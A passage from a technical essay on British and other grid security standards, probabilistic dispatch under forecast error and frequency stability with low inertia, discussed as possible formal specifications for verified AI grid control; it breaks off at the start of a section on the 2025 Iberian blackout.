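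This does not prove that N-1 is wasteful. Bell points out that the value of lost supply is hard to estimate because it depends on who loses power and for how long. A single large blackout may also do far more harm than many small interruptions that add up to the same lost supply. Precautions against listed events often help with unlisted ones too. NESO finds that securing the grid against the loss of any single unit also covers most of the more complex events it models.

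Loss-of-load expectation measures something different, namely whether there is enough generation. It is the expected number of hours in which available capacity falls short of demand:

LOLE = Σₜ P(Cₜ < Dₜ)

with Cₜ the capacity and Dₜ the demand in hour t. The British government adopted a standard of three hours a year in 2013. In the three-bus example, either generator can supply the town alone. If each is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, independently, both are unavailable for 0.02 × 0.02 × 8,760 = 3.5 hours a year. This measure treats a shortage of 1 MW the same as one of 240 MW, and the basic calculation leaves out the network. It is a planning target, and a grid that meets it can still collapse after a fault.

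GARPUR, an EU-funded research project that ended in 2017, developed a criterion for operating decisions. In simplified form, the operator chooses the dispatch u that minimises

C(u) + Σₖ pₖ[Rₖ(u) + Dₖ(u)]

subject to P(the grid stays within acceptable limits) ≥ 1 − ε. Here C is the cost of the dispatch, pₖ is the probability of contingency k, Rₖ is the cost of corrective action and Dₖ is the cost of interruptions. The operator may leave contingencies out of the calculation if their combined expected cost is below a set threshold.

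That last condition would suit guaranteed-safe AI, because the verifier would have to bound the risk it leaves uncovered. But the bound is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. An operator who assumed that failures are independent could discard all the triple losses in the earlier example, and would badly underestimate the risk in a storm, when failures are correlated.

### NESO's frequency report

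Britain already uses probabilities to manage grid frequency. The official investigations into the 2019 power cut led to a change in the SQSS, described in National Grid ESO's *GSR027*. In a regular report, the operator now weighs the risk of large frequency deviations against the cost of preventing them.

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) proposed keeping frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after the loss of any single unit in the balancing mechanism, including small generators that disconnect because frequency changes too fast. NESO would not buy extra protection specifically for near-simultaneous losses of several units, or for faults that also disconnect small generators by disturbing the voltage. It would lower the minimum inertia on the grid, saving an estimated £96 million a year, and buy 200 MW of additional fast response. The report compares several amounts of response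 at the lower level of inertia:

| Additional response | Extra cost per year | Falls to 49.5 Hz | Falls to 49.2 Hz | Falls to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 2.85 a year | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.61m | 2.56 a year | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 29 years |
| 200 MW | £3.23m | 1.85 a year | 1 in 23 years | 1 in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84m | 0.5 a year | 1 in 28 years | 1 in 31 years |
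| 400 MW | £6.45m | 0.05 a year | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 32 years |

The first 200 MW costs about £33 million for each fall to 49.2 Hz that it prevents. The next 100 MW would cost roughly £200 million per fall prevented, which supports NESO's decision to stop at 200 MW. But it would also prevent more than one fall to 49.5 Hz every year, so whether it is worth buying depends on how much harm these milder events do.

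The estimates are sensitive to assumptions about rare events. After reviewing incidents from 2019 to 2024, NESO changed its estimate for the larger simultaneous losses from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. Without additional response, the estimated risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz rose from once in 27 years to about once in seven years. The estimates changed because NESO had learned more about the grid, which was no less secure than before. An AI system's guarantee based on the old figure would have understated this risk by a factor of almost four.

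NESO also estimated that protecting against every simultaneous event in its model would cost another £20 million a year and reduce the risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz to zero, though this counts only the events in the model. The protection would sometimes need 3,000 MW of fast response, far more than NESO thinks the market can provide.

### Who decides the acceptable risk

Bell supports balancing risk against cost but notes that NESO's method contains no test of what probability is acceptable. Calculation alone can't supply one, because somebody has to decide how much customers should pay to avoid an event that may never happen.

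In Britain, NESO makes a recommendation, an industry panel votes on it and Ofgem decides. In May 2025, four panel members supported the frequency report and three abstained. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) records that about a third of the 15 respondents to its consultation supported the policy, while others questioned NESO's methods and the accuracy of its models. In December, Ofgem said it could not reach a conclusion and asked for more evidence. NESO replied that lower inertia would not materially increase the risk, and Ofgem approved the policy in May 2026.

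Dalrymple and colleagues want society to deliberate over the risks that a specification accepts. The British process comes fairly close to this, since the evidence and responses are public and a regulator accountable to Parliament makes the decision. But few people take part. NESO's three webinars on the report drew 26 to 34 people each.

The decision also has to be precise enough to express mathematically, and Bell finds that the SQSS is not. One paragraph lists the events that must not cause unacceptable frequencies, while another requires NESO to take them from the frequency report, and it is unclear whether the report adds to the list or replaces it. For example, the SQSS appears to require protection against a fault that disconnects both circuits to a large power station and also trips small generators nearby, but NESO told Bell it would put this event in a category for which the report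 requires no extra protection. An engineer writing a formal specification would have to choose one reading, and could end up making a decision that belongs to Ofgem.

Even a precise specification would need a lawful override. Under the SQSS, a government minister can direct NESO to act in the interests of national security, which suspends any conflicting obligation in the standard. If a runtime monitor enforced the standard automatically, it would have to recognise such a direction and reject a forged one.

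## Dispatch when wind and solar forecasts are wrong

Faults are rare, but wind and solar forecasts are slightly wrong in almost every half-hour. A schedule that meets the N-1 rule at the forecast wind output can fail it an hour later because the wind has picked up. A guarantee for dispatch therefore has to cover forecast errors as well as contingencies, so it depends on assumptions about how large those errors can be.

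### How large the errors are

In June 2026, NESO's day-ahead wind forecast was off by an average of 3.63 per cent of capacity, compared with a five-year June average of 4.63 per cent. But on 11 June the error reached 3.3 GW, much more than the generation lost in the August 2019 power cut. However, a forecast error develops more slowly than a fault, and the control room can correct for it as newer forecasts arrive.

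Solar was harder to predict. NESO's day-ahead demand forecast was off by 922 MW on average that month, against a five-year average of 546 MW, and NESO names solar as the main obstacle. The largest error was 4.6 GW. In Texas, the system operator ERCOT tracks errors in its forecasts of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026) gives a goal of 4,000 MW for the average day-ahead error. Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, calculates that ERCOT's day-ahead solar forecast was off by 4.98 per cent of capacity during a heatwave in June 2026.

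Forecast errors grow with lead time. NESO finds that forecasts for more than 35 hours ahead have the most influence on its wind score. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) measured how errors grow at individual British wind farms. The table shows how wide a band had to be, as a share of capacity, to contain the actual output of the 12.3 MW Kelmarsh farm 90 per cent of the time.

| Forecasting method | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
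|---|---|---|---|
| Assume output stays the same | 25% | 56% | 111% |
| Extrapolate from past output (ARIMA) | 25% | 52% | 81% |
| Machine learning with weather forecasts (LightGBM) | 21% | 36% | 41% |

Even the best of these bands spans two-fifths of the farm's capacity for forecasts made a day ahead. National forecast errors are proportionally smaller because errors at distant farms partly cancel out.

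### Reserve as a single number

Grid operators have traditionally dealt with forecast errors by holding a fixed amount of reserve for the whole system. An operator multiplies the standard deviation of past errors by a safety factor, often three, and holds that much in addition to the reserve for losing a large power station. Suppose demand errors have a standard deviation of 600 MW and wind errors one of 800 MW. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(600² + 800²) = 1,000 MW, so the operator holds 3,000 MW. If the errors also follow the normal curve, the shortfall exceeds 3,000 MW in about one period in 740.

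This calculation ignores the network. In the three-bus example, the N-1 rule keeps A between 90 and 150 MW, and the cheapest secure dispatch puts it at 150 MW. Suppose a wind farm supplies part of A's output at the same price. If the wind farm produces 10 MW more than forecast, B can turn down to keep supply equal to demand, but A is at 160 MW and the grid is no longer secure.

### Chance constraints

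A chance constraint requires the probability of breaking a limit to stay below a chosen value ε. Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, apply one in each direction to every line l:

P(Fₗ > Rₗ) < ε and P(Fₗ < −Rₗ) < ε

where Fₗ is the flow and Rₗ the limit. If ωⱼ is the forecast error at wind farm j, generator i produces

pᵢ = p̄ᵢ − αᵢ Σⱼ ωⱼ

Here p̄ᵢ is its scheduled output and αᵢ is its share of the correction, with the shares adding up to 1. Operators normally fix these shares far in advance, but here the optimiser chooses them along with the schedule.

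Under the DC model, each line flow is its forecast value plus a weighted sum of the errors. If the errors are independent and normal with zero mean, the first constraint becomes

F̄ₗ + z√(Σⱼ aₗⱼ²σⱼ²) ≤ Rₗ

where F̄ₗ is the forecast flow, aₗⱼ is the flow that each megawatt of error at farm j adds to the line, σⱼ is the standard deviation of that error, and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk. The square root makes the problem harder than a linear program, but it is still convex. Bienstock and colleagues solved it for a 2,746-bus model of the Polish grid in 20 seconds on a laptop.

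In the three-bus example, suppose the forecast error at A has a standard deviation of 10 MW and B makes up the difference. To keep the risk of exceeding 150 MW to 5 per cent, the operator can schedule at most 150 − 16.4 = 133.6 MW at A. This costs £658 an hour more on average than the secure dispatch without forecast errors. The lower limit of 90 MW is more than four standard deviations below the scheduled output, so it adds almost nothing to the risk.

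The 5 per cent risk is of going above 150 MW, which would overload line A–B only if line A–C also failed. If A–C fails once in ten years, independently of the wind, this would happen about once in 200 years. It would happen more often if strong wind both raises output at A and brings down the line, as it may.

Dispatch that ignores forecast errors can overload power lines. Bienstock and colleagues added four wind farms, supplying 5 per cent of demand, to a 118-bus test network. Standard dispatch kept every line within its limit when wind output matched the forecast, but with realistic fluctuations five lines exceeded their limits at least 8 per cent of the time.

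### When the probabilities mislead

Bienstock and colleagues limit the risk for each line separately, so the chance that at least one line exceeds its limit can be much higher than the risk allowed for any one line. If 20 lines each have a 5 per cent risk and the risks are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A joint chance constraint limits this combined probability. A simple way to satisfy it is to divide the allowed risk equally among the lines. For a joint risk of 5 per cent, each of the 20 lines gets 0.25 per cent, and the safety margin rises from 1.645 to 2.81 standard deviations. This works whatever the correlation between the lines, but it wastes capacity if the same gust would overload several of them at once.

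Correlation between wind farms' forecast errors is a bigger problem, because it makes the total error larger than the formula predicts. If ten farms each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the standard deviation of their total error is 32 MW if the errors are independent, 61 MW if each pair has a correlation of 0.3, and 100 MW if they are perfectly correlated. Bienstock and colleagues justify assuming independence by noting that wind at 10 metres a second travels only about 10 km in a 15-minute dispatch period. That is reasonable for gusts but not for day-ahead forecasts, because a weather front that arrives early can make the forecast wrong for a whole region.

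Errors may also have fatter tails than the normal distribution, which makes very large errors more common. With the same 10 MW standard deviation, 4.9 per cent of errors from the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution exceed 16.4 MW, slightly fewer than under the normal distribution, but errors above 40 MW are about 55 times as common. Assuming normal errors may therefore be adequate for a 5 per cent constraint, but not for a guarantee that limits the risk to one in 10,000.

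Bienstock and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a dispatch designed for a 2.27 per cent risk on a model of a grid in the US Pacific Northwest. The highest risk on any line was 2.97 per cent with Laplace errors and 4.57 per cent with a very lopsided distribution, but two of the fat-tailed distributions gave a lower risk than intended. A biased forecast raised the risk much more, to as much as 15 per cent when average wind output differed from the forecast by 25 per cent. Real forecasts can be biased. Enverus reports that ERCOT's forecast consistently overestimated solar output during the June heatwave.

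### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation requires the dispatch to work for every error in a chosen uncertainty set, however probable each error is. If the error at A can be up to 30 MW in either direction, the upper limit requires a schedule of at most 120 MW and the lower limit requires at least 120 MW. A must therefore be scheduled at exactly 120 MW, which costs £1,200 an hour more than the secure dispatch. If the error can be up to 40 MW, the schedule would have to be both at most 110 MW and at least 130 MW, so no dispatch can meet both limits for every error.

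The guarantee holds for every forecast error in the set, however the errors are distributed or correlated, but doesn't cover errors outside it. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MW, they exceed 30 MW in either direction about 0.3 per cent of the time.

For many wind farms, assuming the worst error at every one at once is very expensive. A common remedy is a budget of uncertainty:

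|eⱼ| ≤ rⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ |eⱼ|/rⱼ ≤ Γ

where eⱼ is the error at farm j and rⱼ its largest allowed value. With four farms, each off by at most 30 MW, and Γ = 2, the total error can reach 60 MW instead of 120 MW. But this saving assumes that the farms will not all be badly wrong together, so the weather front that defeats the independence assumption can defeat the budget as well.

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues extended the approach to unit commitment in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*. Their model has the form

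min over x of [F(x) + max over d in D of (min over y of c(y))]

The operator first chooses which stations to switch on, x, at a cost F(x). The worst net demand d in the set D then occurs, and the operator chooses the cheapest dispatch y that the running stations can provide. This is less wasteful than fixing the dispatch in advance, but the model sets the dispatch as if the whole day's demand were already known. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* shows that the hour-by-hour order matters when stations change output slowly and net demand varies a lot. For example, a station may need to start increasing its output at four o'clock for a drop in wind that nobody can foresee until six.

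ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, has come closest to putting this work into practice. Some of its staff helped develop the method, and a page from the industry group ESIG describes how the operator was applying it in "Do Not Exceed" dispatch. Every five minutes, the operator sends each plant an upper limit, and the plant may produce anything from zero up to that limit (ISO New England, 2015). The system went live for wind and some hydro plants on 25 May 2016 (ISO New England, *ISO-NE incorporates wind-powered resources into real-time dispatch*, 2016). The operator extended the requirement to solar from 5 December 2023 (ISO New England, 2023).

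Such a limit changes the uncertainty instead of just estimating it. In the three-bus example, a limit on the wind farm could keep A's total output at or below 150 MW. Only shortfalls would then matter, so the operator could schedule A anywhere between 130 and 150 MW even with errors of up to 40 MW. But the farm has to waste wind when there is more than expected, and the guarantee depends on the farm staying within the limit.

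### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probability of a violation but requires the limit on it to hold for every distribution P in a set 𝒫:

P(a limit is broken) ≤ ε for every P in 𝒫

The set plays the same role as the one that the world model returns in the definition from Dalrymple and colleagues.

The set may contain every distribution with a given mean and variance. Bienstock and colleagues mention this option, which uses Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever the distribution, the chance of an error of at least k standard deviations is at most 1/k². With 120 MW scheduled at A, both limits are three standard deviations away, so the risk of breaking either is at most 1/9, or 11 per cent. Every other schedule has a bound at least as high, so no dispatch can guarantee a risk of 5 per cent or less. If we also assume that the distribution has a single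 peak, a sharper inequality reduces the bound to 4/(9k²), or 4.9 per cent, and 120 MW becomes acceptable. Whether a safe dispatch exists therefore depends on the single-peak assumption, which might not hold for a wind farm that is usually either at full output or shut down by a storm.

Another way to define the set is to include every distribution close to the historical errors. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness as the average number of megawatts the errors would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every past error at A was within 20 MW and the set allows an average shift of 0.5 MW. At a schedule of 120 MW, an error would have to move by more than 10 MW to break a limit, and an average shift of 0.5 MW can move at most 0.5/10 = 5 per cent of the probability that far. A checker can confirm this in one line, but the calculation doesn't prove that 0.5 MW was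 a reasonable choice.

*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017) combines the Wasserstein distance with an approximation of the AC equations, and *A two-step approach to Wasserstein distributionally robust chance- and security-constrained dispatch* (2022) accounts for contingencies. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) uses relative entropy instead and limits the probability that any constraint is violated.

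### Conformal forecasts

Machine-learned forecasts often come with a band that is supposed to contain the actual output, say, 90 per cent of the time, but many bands do so less often. Conformal prediction corrects them using past errors. For a past forecast with a band from l to u and an actual output y, the score is

s = max(l − y, y − u)

The score is positive if y fell outside the band and negative if it fell inside. For 90 per cent coverage with 99 past forecasts, the method takes the 90th smallest score and widens the next band by that amount at each end. If that score is 4 MW, a band of 100 to 140 MW becomes 96 to 144 MW.

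The method works with any forecaster, including a neural network that nobody understands. It requires the past and future scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) also gives an upper bound on this probability, which is 91 per cent here if no two scores are equal.

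An operator can use the corrected band as the uncertainty set for a robust dispatch. If a band with 95 per cent coverage extends 30 MW either side of the forecast at A, scheduling 120 MW keeps A within both limits at least 95 per cent of the time, without assuming that forecast errors follow a normal curve. The 95 per cent figure is an average over all forecasts and may not hold on windy days.

Somers tested six forecasting methods at two British wind farms and found this problem. Conformal correction brought average coverage close to 90 per cent, but for several methods the day-ahead bands covered too much in light winds and too little in strong ones. Correcting separately for light, medium and strong forecast winds raised coverage in strong winds to between 87 and 92 per cent. It also reduced the energy outside the bands in strong winds by more than 40 per cent and made the bands slightly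 narrower overall.

Conformal correction failed when the weather forecast was wrong. In 16 per cent of the periods when the wind was strong, the forecast had predicted medium wind, and coverage fell to about 55 per cent with or without the correction. In most strong-wind misses, output was above the band. For a wind farm's owner this may only mean selling the surplus cheaply, but at A it would push output towards the 150 MW limit.

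Wind data are not exchangeable, because consecutive hours resemble each other and seasons change. Forecasters can respond by adjusting the correction continually, widening the next bands after a miss and narrowing them after a success. Somers found that choosing the best adaptive rule in hindsight improved a combined score for width and misses by 3.5 per cent at 30 minutes, but made it 1 per cent worse at 24 hours, probably because feedback on a day-ahead forecast arrives too late to help. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead weights past errors by context, and *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) combines several models to produce bands for different lead times.

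If the change in the weather is known, weighting the past scores can restore the guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that each score should be weighted by how common its conditions are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. If strong winds made up 10 per cent of past hours and will make up 30 per cent of next month's, each score from those windy hours counts three times as much. The method assumes that the same weather still produces the same range of outputs, and in practice someone has to estimate the weights.

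Weighting cannot help with weather that is missing from the calibration data, because there are no past scores to weight. In June 2026, Britain had a provisional record June temperature of 37.7°C, and NESO reports that its existing tools and machine-learning models performed poorly in the conditions. The heat also appeared to affect the solar panels, so even correct weights might not have restored coverage. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) simply rates the risk of large errors two days ahead as low, medium or high. For 1 August 2026 it rated the peak-hour risk for net load as high, meaning a possible underestimate of more than 4,000 MW, but it does not attach probabilities to these ratings.

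A runtime monitor could compare each day's weather forecast with the calibration data and trigger a wider margin when the data contains few similar conditions. This would have caught the June heatwave but missed the worst cases in Somers's study, in which an ordinary-looking forecast was wrong about the wind.

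## Frequency stability with little inertia

The sudden loss of a large power station, unlike an error in a wind forecast, can push frequency past a limit in about two seconds, before anyone can act. The schedule therefore has to include enough inertia and fast response.

### The swing equation

Engineers measure a grid's inertia as the kinetic energy E of all the machines turning in step with it at 50 Hz. The usual unit is the gigavolt-ampere-second (GVA·s), enough energy to supply 1,000 MW for one second.

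Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so at frequency f the machines hold E(f/f₀)², where f₀ is 50 Hz. If the grid suddenly loses an amount ΔP of generation, the machines cover the gap from this store:

d/dt [E(f/f₀)²] = −ΔP

Differentiating the left-hand side gives 2E(f/f₀²)(df/dt). At the moment of the loss f equals f₀, so

df/dt = −ΔP f₀/(2E)

This is a form of the swing equation, and df/dt is the rate of change of frequency. For a loss of 1,800 MW with 200 GVA·s of inertia, the rate is 1,800 × 50/400,000 = 0.225 Hz per second. The table shows how long frequency would take to reach 49.2 Hz if nothing responded. The last column uses a starting frequency of 49.85 Hz, as NESO's calculations do, because frequency may already be low when a fault occurs.

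| Inertia (GVA·s) | Initial rate (Hz/s) | Time from 50 Hz | Time from 49.85 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.225 | 3.6 s | 2.9 s |
| 140 | 0.321 | 2.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 120 | 0.375 | 2.1 s | 1.7 s |
| 102 | 0.441 | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |

E is the energy that remains after the loss. When a power station trips, the grid also loses the station's inertia, but losing a direct-current cable from abroad doesn't reduce inertia because the cable provides none.

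A fast fall in frequency can also make the loss of generation bigger. Small generators have relays that disconnect them if their local network seems to have been cut off from the main grid, and some of these relays are triggered by a rapid change in frequency. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) counts up to 126 MW of generation with relays set at 0.125 Hz/s, 67 MW at 0.2 Hz/s and 190 MW at 0.5 Hz/s, including safety margins. With 102 GVA·s of inertia, losing 1,800 MW could trip the first two groups. The total loss would then be 1,993 MW and the rate 0.49 Hz/s, just below the third group's setting. If losing the power station also removed 5 GVA·s of inertia, the rate would be 0.51 Hz/s, enough to trip the third group too. NESO expects only part of this capacity to trip in practice, but a verifier that ignored these thresholds could miss a sudden jump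 in the loss.

### The lowest point and the recovery

Frequency stops falling when extra generation and reduced demand together match the loss. Automatic response weakens as frequency recovers, so by itself it usually leaves the grid steady slightly below 50 Hz. Slower reserve then brings frequency back to normal.

Suppose response starts τ seconds after the loss and rises steadily to R megawatts over the next T seconds. If R is at least ΔP and demand doesn't change, frequency falls by

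Δf = (f₀ΔP/2E) × (τ + TΔP/2R)

The first factor is the initial rate at which frequency falls. The second is an effective delay, the time frequency would take to fall as far as it actually does if it kept falling at that rate with no response.

NESO requires a battery providing Dynamic Containment to start responding within 0.55 seconds and reach full output within one second. If batteries replace the whole 1,800 MW at these limits, the effective delay is 0.775 seconds. Frequency then falls by 0.29 Hz with 120 GVA·s of inertia and by 0.34 Hz with 102 GVA·s. If the response came instead from power stations that started after two seconds and took another eight to reach full output, the effective delay would be six seconds. Limiting the fall to 0.8 Hz would then require about 338 GVA·s.

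The real fall would differ somewhat from these figures, because Dynamic Containment reaches full output only at 49.5 Hz, which deepens the fall, and motors draw less power as they slow down, which reduces it. But the calculation supports Bell's view that inertia is useful but not essential, since any store of energy can do the same job if it is large and fast enough.

In a frequency event in June 2025, one battery responded about as fast as the rules allow, and NESO reports that batteries across the market generally respond faster than the required minimum. But the rules do not yet specify how a battery must measure frequency, and slow measurement delays the response. With 102 GVA·s of inertia, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay would deepen the fall in frequency by 0.044 Hz.

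### Britain's limits

The largest single loss that the British security standard allows for is 1,800 MW, up from 1,320 MW before April 2014. Each day, NESO plans for the loss of the largest unit running that day. After such a loss, frequency must stay between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz and, if it falls below 49.5 Hz, return to that level within a minute.

The relays that start to disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz work in up to eight stages. Each stage now also disconnects many small generators, which works against its purpose. The last full review of the scheme was in 2001, and NESO plans a new one that will probably run into 2027.

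The minimum level of inertia has fallen as batteries have done more to stabilise frequency. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) records an earlier cut from 140 to 120 GVA·s and approves a further one to 102. NESO will go to 110 first and stay there for at least ten weeks. Before the final step, it wants at least 20 half-hours of operation between 110 and 120 GVA·s and at least one major frequency event at low inertia. This is a sensible precaution, but ten hours of operation can reveal little about rare faults.

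In the critical blog post *NESO Suffers Credibility Outage*, Turver says that the limit in force was still 120 GVA·s in July 2026 and that NESO's published half-hourly figures sometimes fall below it. This may be because the figures leave out roughly 10 GVA·s from plants on special stability contracts. A formal specification would have to define which sources of inertia count towards the limit.

NESO compared four possible minimum levels:

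| Minimum inertia (GVA·s) | Annual cost | Falls to 49.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | £524m | 1 in 7.40 years |
| 120 | £266m | 1 in 7.28 years |
| 110 | £198m | 1 in 7.25 years |
| 102 | £170m | 1 in 7.24 years |

The risk hardly changes because NESO assumes it will buy enough fast response at each level to make up for the missing inertia. The comparison is good evidence that response can replace inertia if batteries perform as modelled, but it doesn't measure the risk that they won't. The savings are also uncertain. Ofgem (2023) reported an estimate of £5 million for going from 120 to 100 GVA·s, while the latest figure for going from 120 to 102 GVA·s is £96 million.

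### One frequency for the whole country

NESO's model treats Great Britain as a single bus with one frequency, and the control room uses the same calculation to decide how much response it needs. On 14 March 2025, several trips within 15 seconds removed 1,876 MW, and the model closely reproduced the recorded frequency. A consultancy rebuilt the model in different software and got the same results. The match makes a coding error unlikely, but both versions would share any wrong assumption.

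NESO has to estimate inertia because it doesn't monitor every motor and small generator. It does this by applying the swing equation to past faults. If a loss of 1,000 MW makes frequency fall at 0.2 Hz/s, total inertia must be 125 GVA·s. If the known power stations account for 105 GVA·s, the other 20 comes from local networks. NESO plans with a low value that about 95 per cent of past events exceeded.

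A single-bus model cannot show regional differences in frequency. In the first second after a fault, frequency can fall faster near the lost generator than at the other end of the country, so nearby relays may trip even when the national average is within limits. Respondents to the consultation on the lower limit raised this concern, and Ofgem records that NESO considered it outside the report's immediate scope.

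### Why inverters are harder to model

Engineers can use a few physical constants to calculate how much energy a rotating machine will release. An inverter, the electronic device that connects a battery, solar farm or modern wind turbine to the grid, switches current on and off thousands of times a second under software control. Manufacturers often keep this software secret, and an update can change a plant's behaviour even if the equipment stays the same. Bell recommends that NESO secure access to sufficiently detailed models and ensure that owners manage software updates properly.

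Most inverters today are grid-following. They measure the voltage wave at their terminals and inject current in step with it, so they need other equipment to maintain that wave. A grid-following battery can respond to a fall in frequency, but only after measuring it.

How well this works depends on the strength of the grid, meaning how little its voltage changes when a plant changes its current. A common measure is the short-circuit ratio, which is the power that would flow into a short circuit at the connection point divided by the plant's rating. If a 500 MW wind farm connects where this power is 1,500 MVA, the ratio is 3, and the farm's full current causes a voltage of about a third of nominal across the grid's reactance. If the loss of a line halves the ratio to 1.5, that voltage doubles to about two-thirds of nominal. The inverter is then following a voltage wave that its own current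 strongly distorts, and controls that were stable before the fault may become unstable.

A grid-forming inverter creates its own voltage wave. When the rest of the grid slows, the grid's wave falls behind the inverter's in phase, so power flows out of the inverter almost immediately, without waiting for a frequency measurement. The inverter needs stored energy and spare capacity to supply this power. It can usually carry only slightly more than its rated current, while a rotating machine can supply several times its rating during a short circuit. At the current limit, the inverter's software has to switch to different behaviour, and a model that assumes a steady voltage wave no longer applies.

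### Phasor and electromagnetic transient simulation

Engineers simulate the seconds after a fault in two main ways. One is phasor simulation, which describes each voltage by its magnitude and angle, assuming the wave stays close to a smooth 50 Hz curve. It can show generators swinging against each other and frequency falling at different rates in different places. Bell says that NESO and the transmission owners use software that can do this, and a model of the British network may have 1,000 nodes or more.

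Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms. It can show an inverter failing to track the grid's voltage, reaching its current limit or interacting with a nearby plant. It takes far more computation than phasor simulation. With typical time steps, 20 simulated seconds might need 4,000 steps of 5 milliseconds in a phasor simulation and a million steps of 20 microseconds in an EMT simulation, and each EMT step also involves more variables. An operator can't run an EMT simulation for every contingency each time the dispatch changes.

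### Oscillations below the grid's frequency

Sub-synchronous oscillations, which are slower than the grid's normal 50 or 60 cycles a second, show why the extra detail can matter. In October 2009, a fault in south Texas left wind farms connected to the grid only through a line with series capacitors. Such capacitors cancel part of a line's reactance so that it can carry more power, but they also create a resonance at

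fᵣ = f₀√(X_C/X_L)

where X_C is the reactance of the capacitors and X_L that of the line and everything in series with it, both at normal frequency. If the capacitors cancel a quarter of the reactance on a 60 Hz grid, the resonance is at 30 Hz. In Texas, the turbines' controls amplified the oscillation instead of damping it, and the growing currents damaged turbines. A poorly damped oscillation also preceded the Hornsea wind farm's loss of output in the August 2019 power cut.

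A power flow calculation might not have revealed the danger in Texas, because it assumes that the grid settles after the fault. An ordinary phasor simulation could have missed it too, because it treats the line as responding instantly and so leaves out the energy that passes back and forth between the capacitors and the line's magnetic field.

The British security standard forbids unacceptable sub-synchronous oscillations after any fault on its list, so a safety specification should cover them. NESO cannot check for them with its single-bus model. In January 2026, NESO revised the oscillation-damping requirements in one of its stability contracts, but meeting such requirements at each plant does not rule out interactions between plants.

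### Grid-forming plants in service

Britain's first grid-forming battery, at Blackhillock in Scotland, has operated since March 2025. Zhou's *GB Grid-Forming Deployments Experience* gives its capacity as 200 MW and its contracted inertia as 380 MW·s (0.38 GVA·s). By the swing equation, this inertia supplies about 15 MW when frequency changes at 1 Hz/s. Replacing the 18 GVA·s between the old and new minimum levels would take 48 such contracts. A 200 MW battery can therefore support national frequency much more through fast response than through this amount of inertia. Its grid-forming controls are more valuable locally, where they help hold voltage steady.

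NESO used data from a frequency event in March 2025 to compare the battery's actual output with an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model of the plant and with the swing equation. World models should be tested this way, but one event cannot show how the controls behave during a nearby short circuit or when they reach their limit on current.

Rotating machines still provide most of the inertia NESO has bought through its long-term stability contracts. In the Scottish round that included Blackhillock, NESO chose five grid-forming batteries and five synchronous compensators, which are heavy machines that spin without generating power. NESO reports that five of these sites have started operating. A later round for England and Wales was open to both technologies, but all 29 contracts went to synchronous compensators. In August 2026, NESO proposed a way to buy extra inertia at short notice without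 paying for generation it doesn't need.

### What fits into a dispatch rule

The limit on the initial rate of fall is easy to add to a unit commitment program. Let uⱼ be 1 if unit j is on, Eⱼ its stored energy, pᵢ the output of unit i and r the highest acceptable rate. For every unit i that might fail,

f₀pᵢ ≤ 2r(Σⱼ Eⱼuⱼ − Eᵢuᵢ)

This is linear, so an ordinary mixed-integer solver can handle it. With r at 0.5 Hz/s, an 1,800 MW loss requires 90 GVA·s of inertia to remain, and reducing the largest unit to 1,500 MW lowers the requirement to 75 GVA·s. To account for small generators that might also trip, the operator can add a fixed allowance to the loss.

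The limit on the lowest point is harder because inertia and response multiply each other. For a fall of at most F, the earlier formula becomes

ΔP² ≤ (4R/f₀T) × (EF − f₀τΔP/2)

For fixed τ and T, this is a convex cone of the same type as in the SOC relaxation, so solvers can handle it too. The formula no longer holds when output depends on frequency or when several services act at different speeds. NESO's method avoids this problem by calculating in advance the largest loss that a given combination of inertia and response can withstand, then comparing each possible event with that figure. If a verifier can prove that extra inertia never deepens the modelled fall in frequency, a result for 102 GVA·s applies to every schedule with more inertia and the same response.

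No similar shortcut exists for inverter controls and oscillations, because switching on another plant can help or hurt. Engineers can run EMT studies in advance and turn the results into simple limits, such as a cap on a wind farm's output while a certain line is out of service. A runtime monitor could enforce these limits instantly, but it would have to reject any combination of plants and lines that the studies did not cover. An AI system that looks for cheaper schedules may often propose such combinations, and each would have to wait for a new study.

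## Voltage stability and the 2025 Iberian blackout

A grid can have plenty of inertia and still collapse because voltage moves out of range. This happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when voltage rose until protection systems disconnected power stations.

### Why reactive power has to be local

If we ignore resistance, the reactive power that arrives at the far end of a line is

Q = Vᵣ(Vₛ cos δ − Vᵣ)/x

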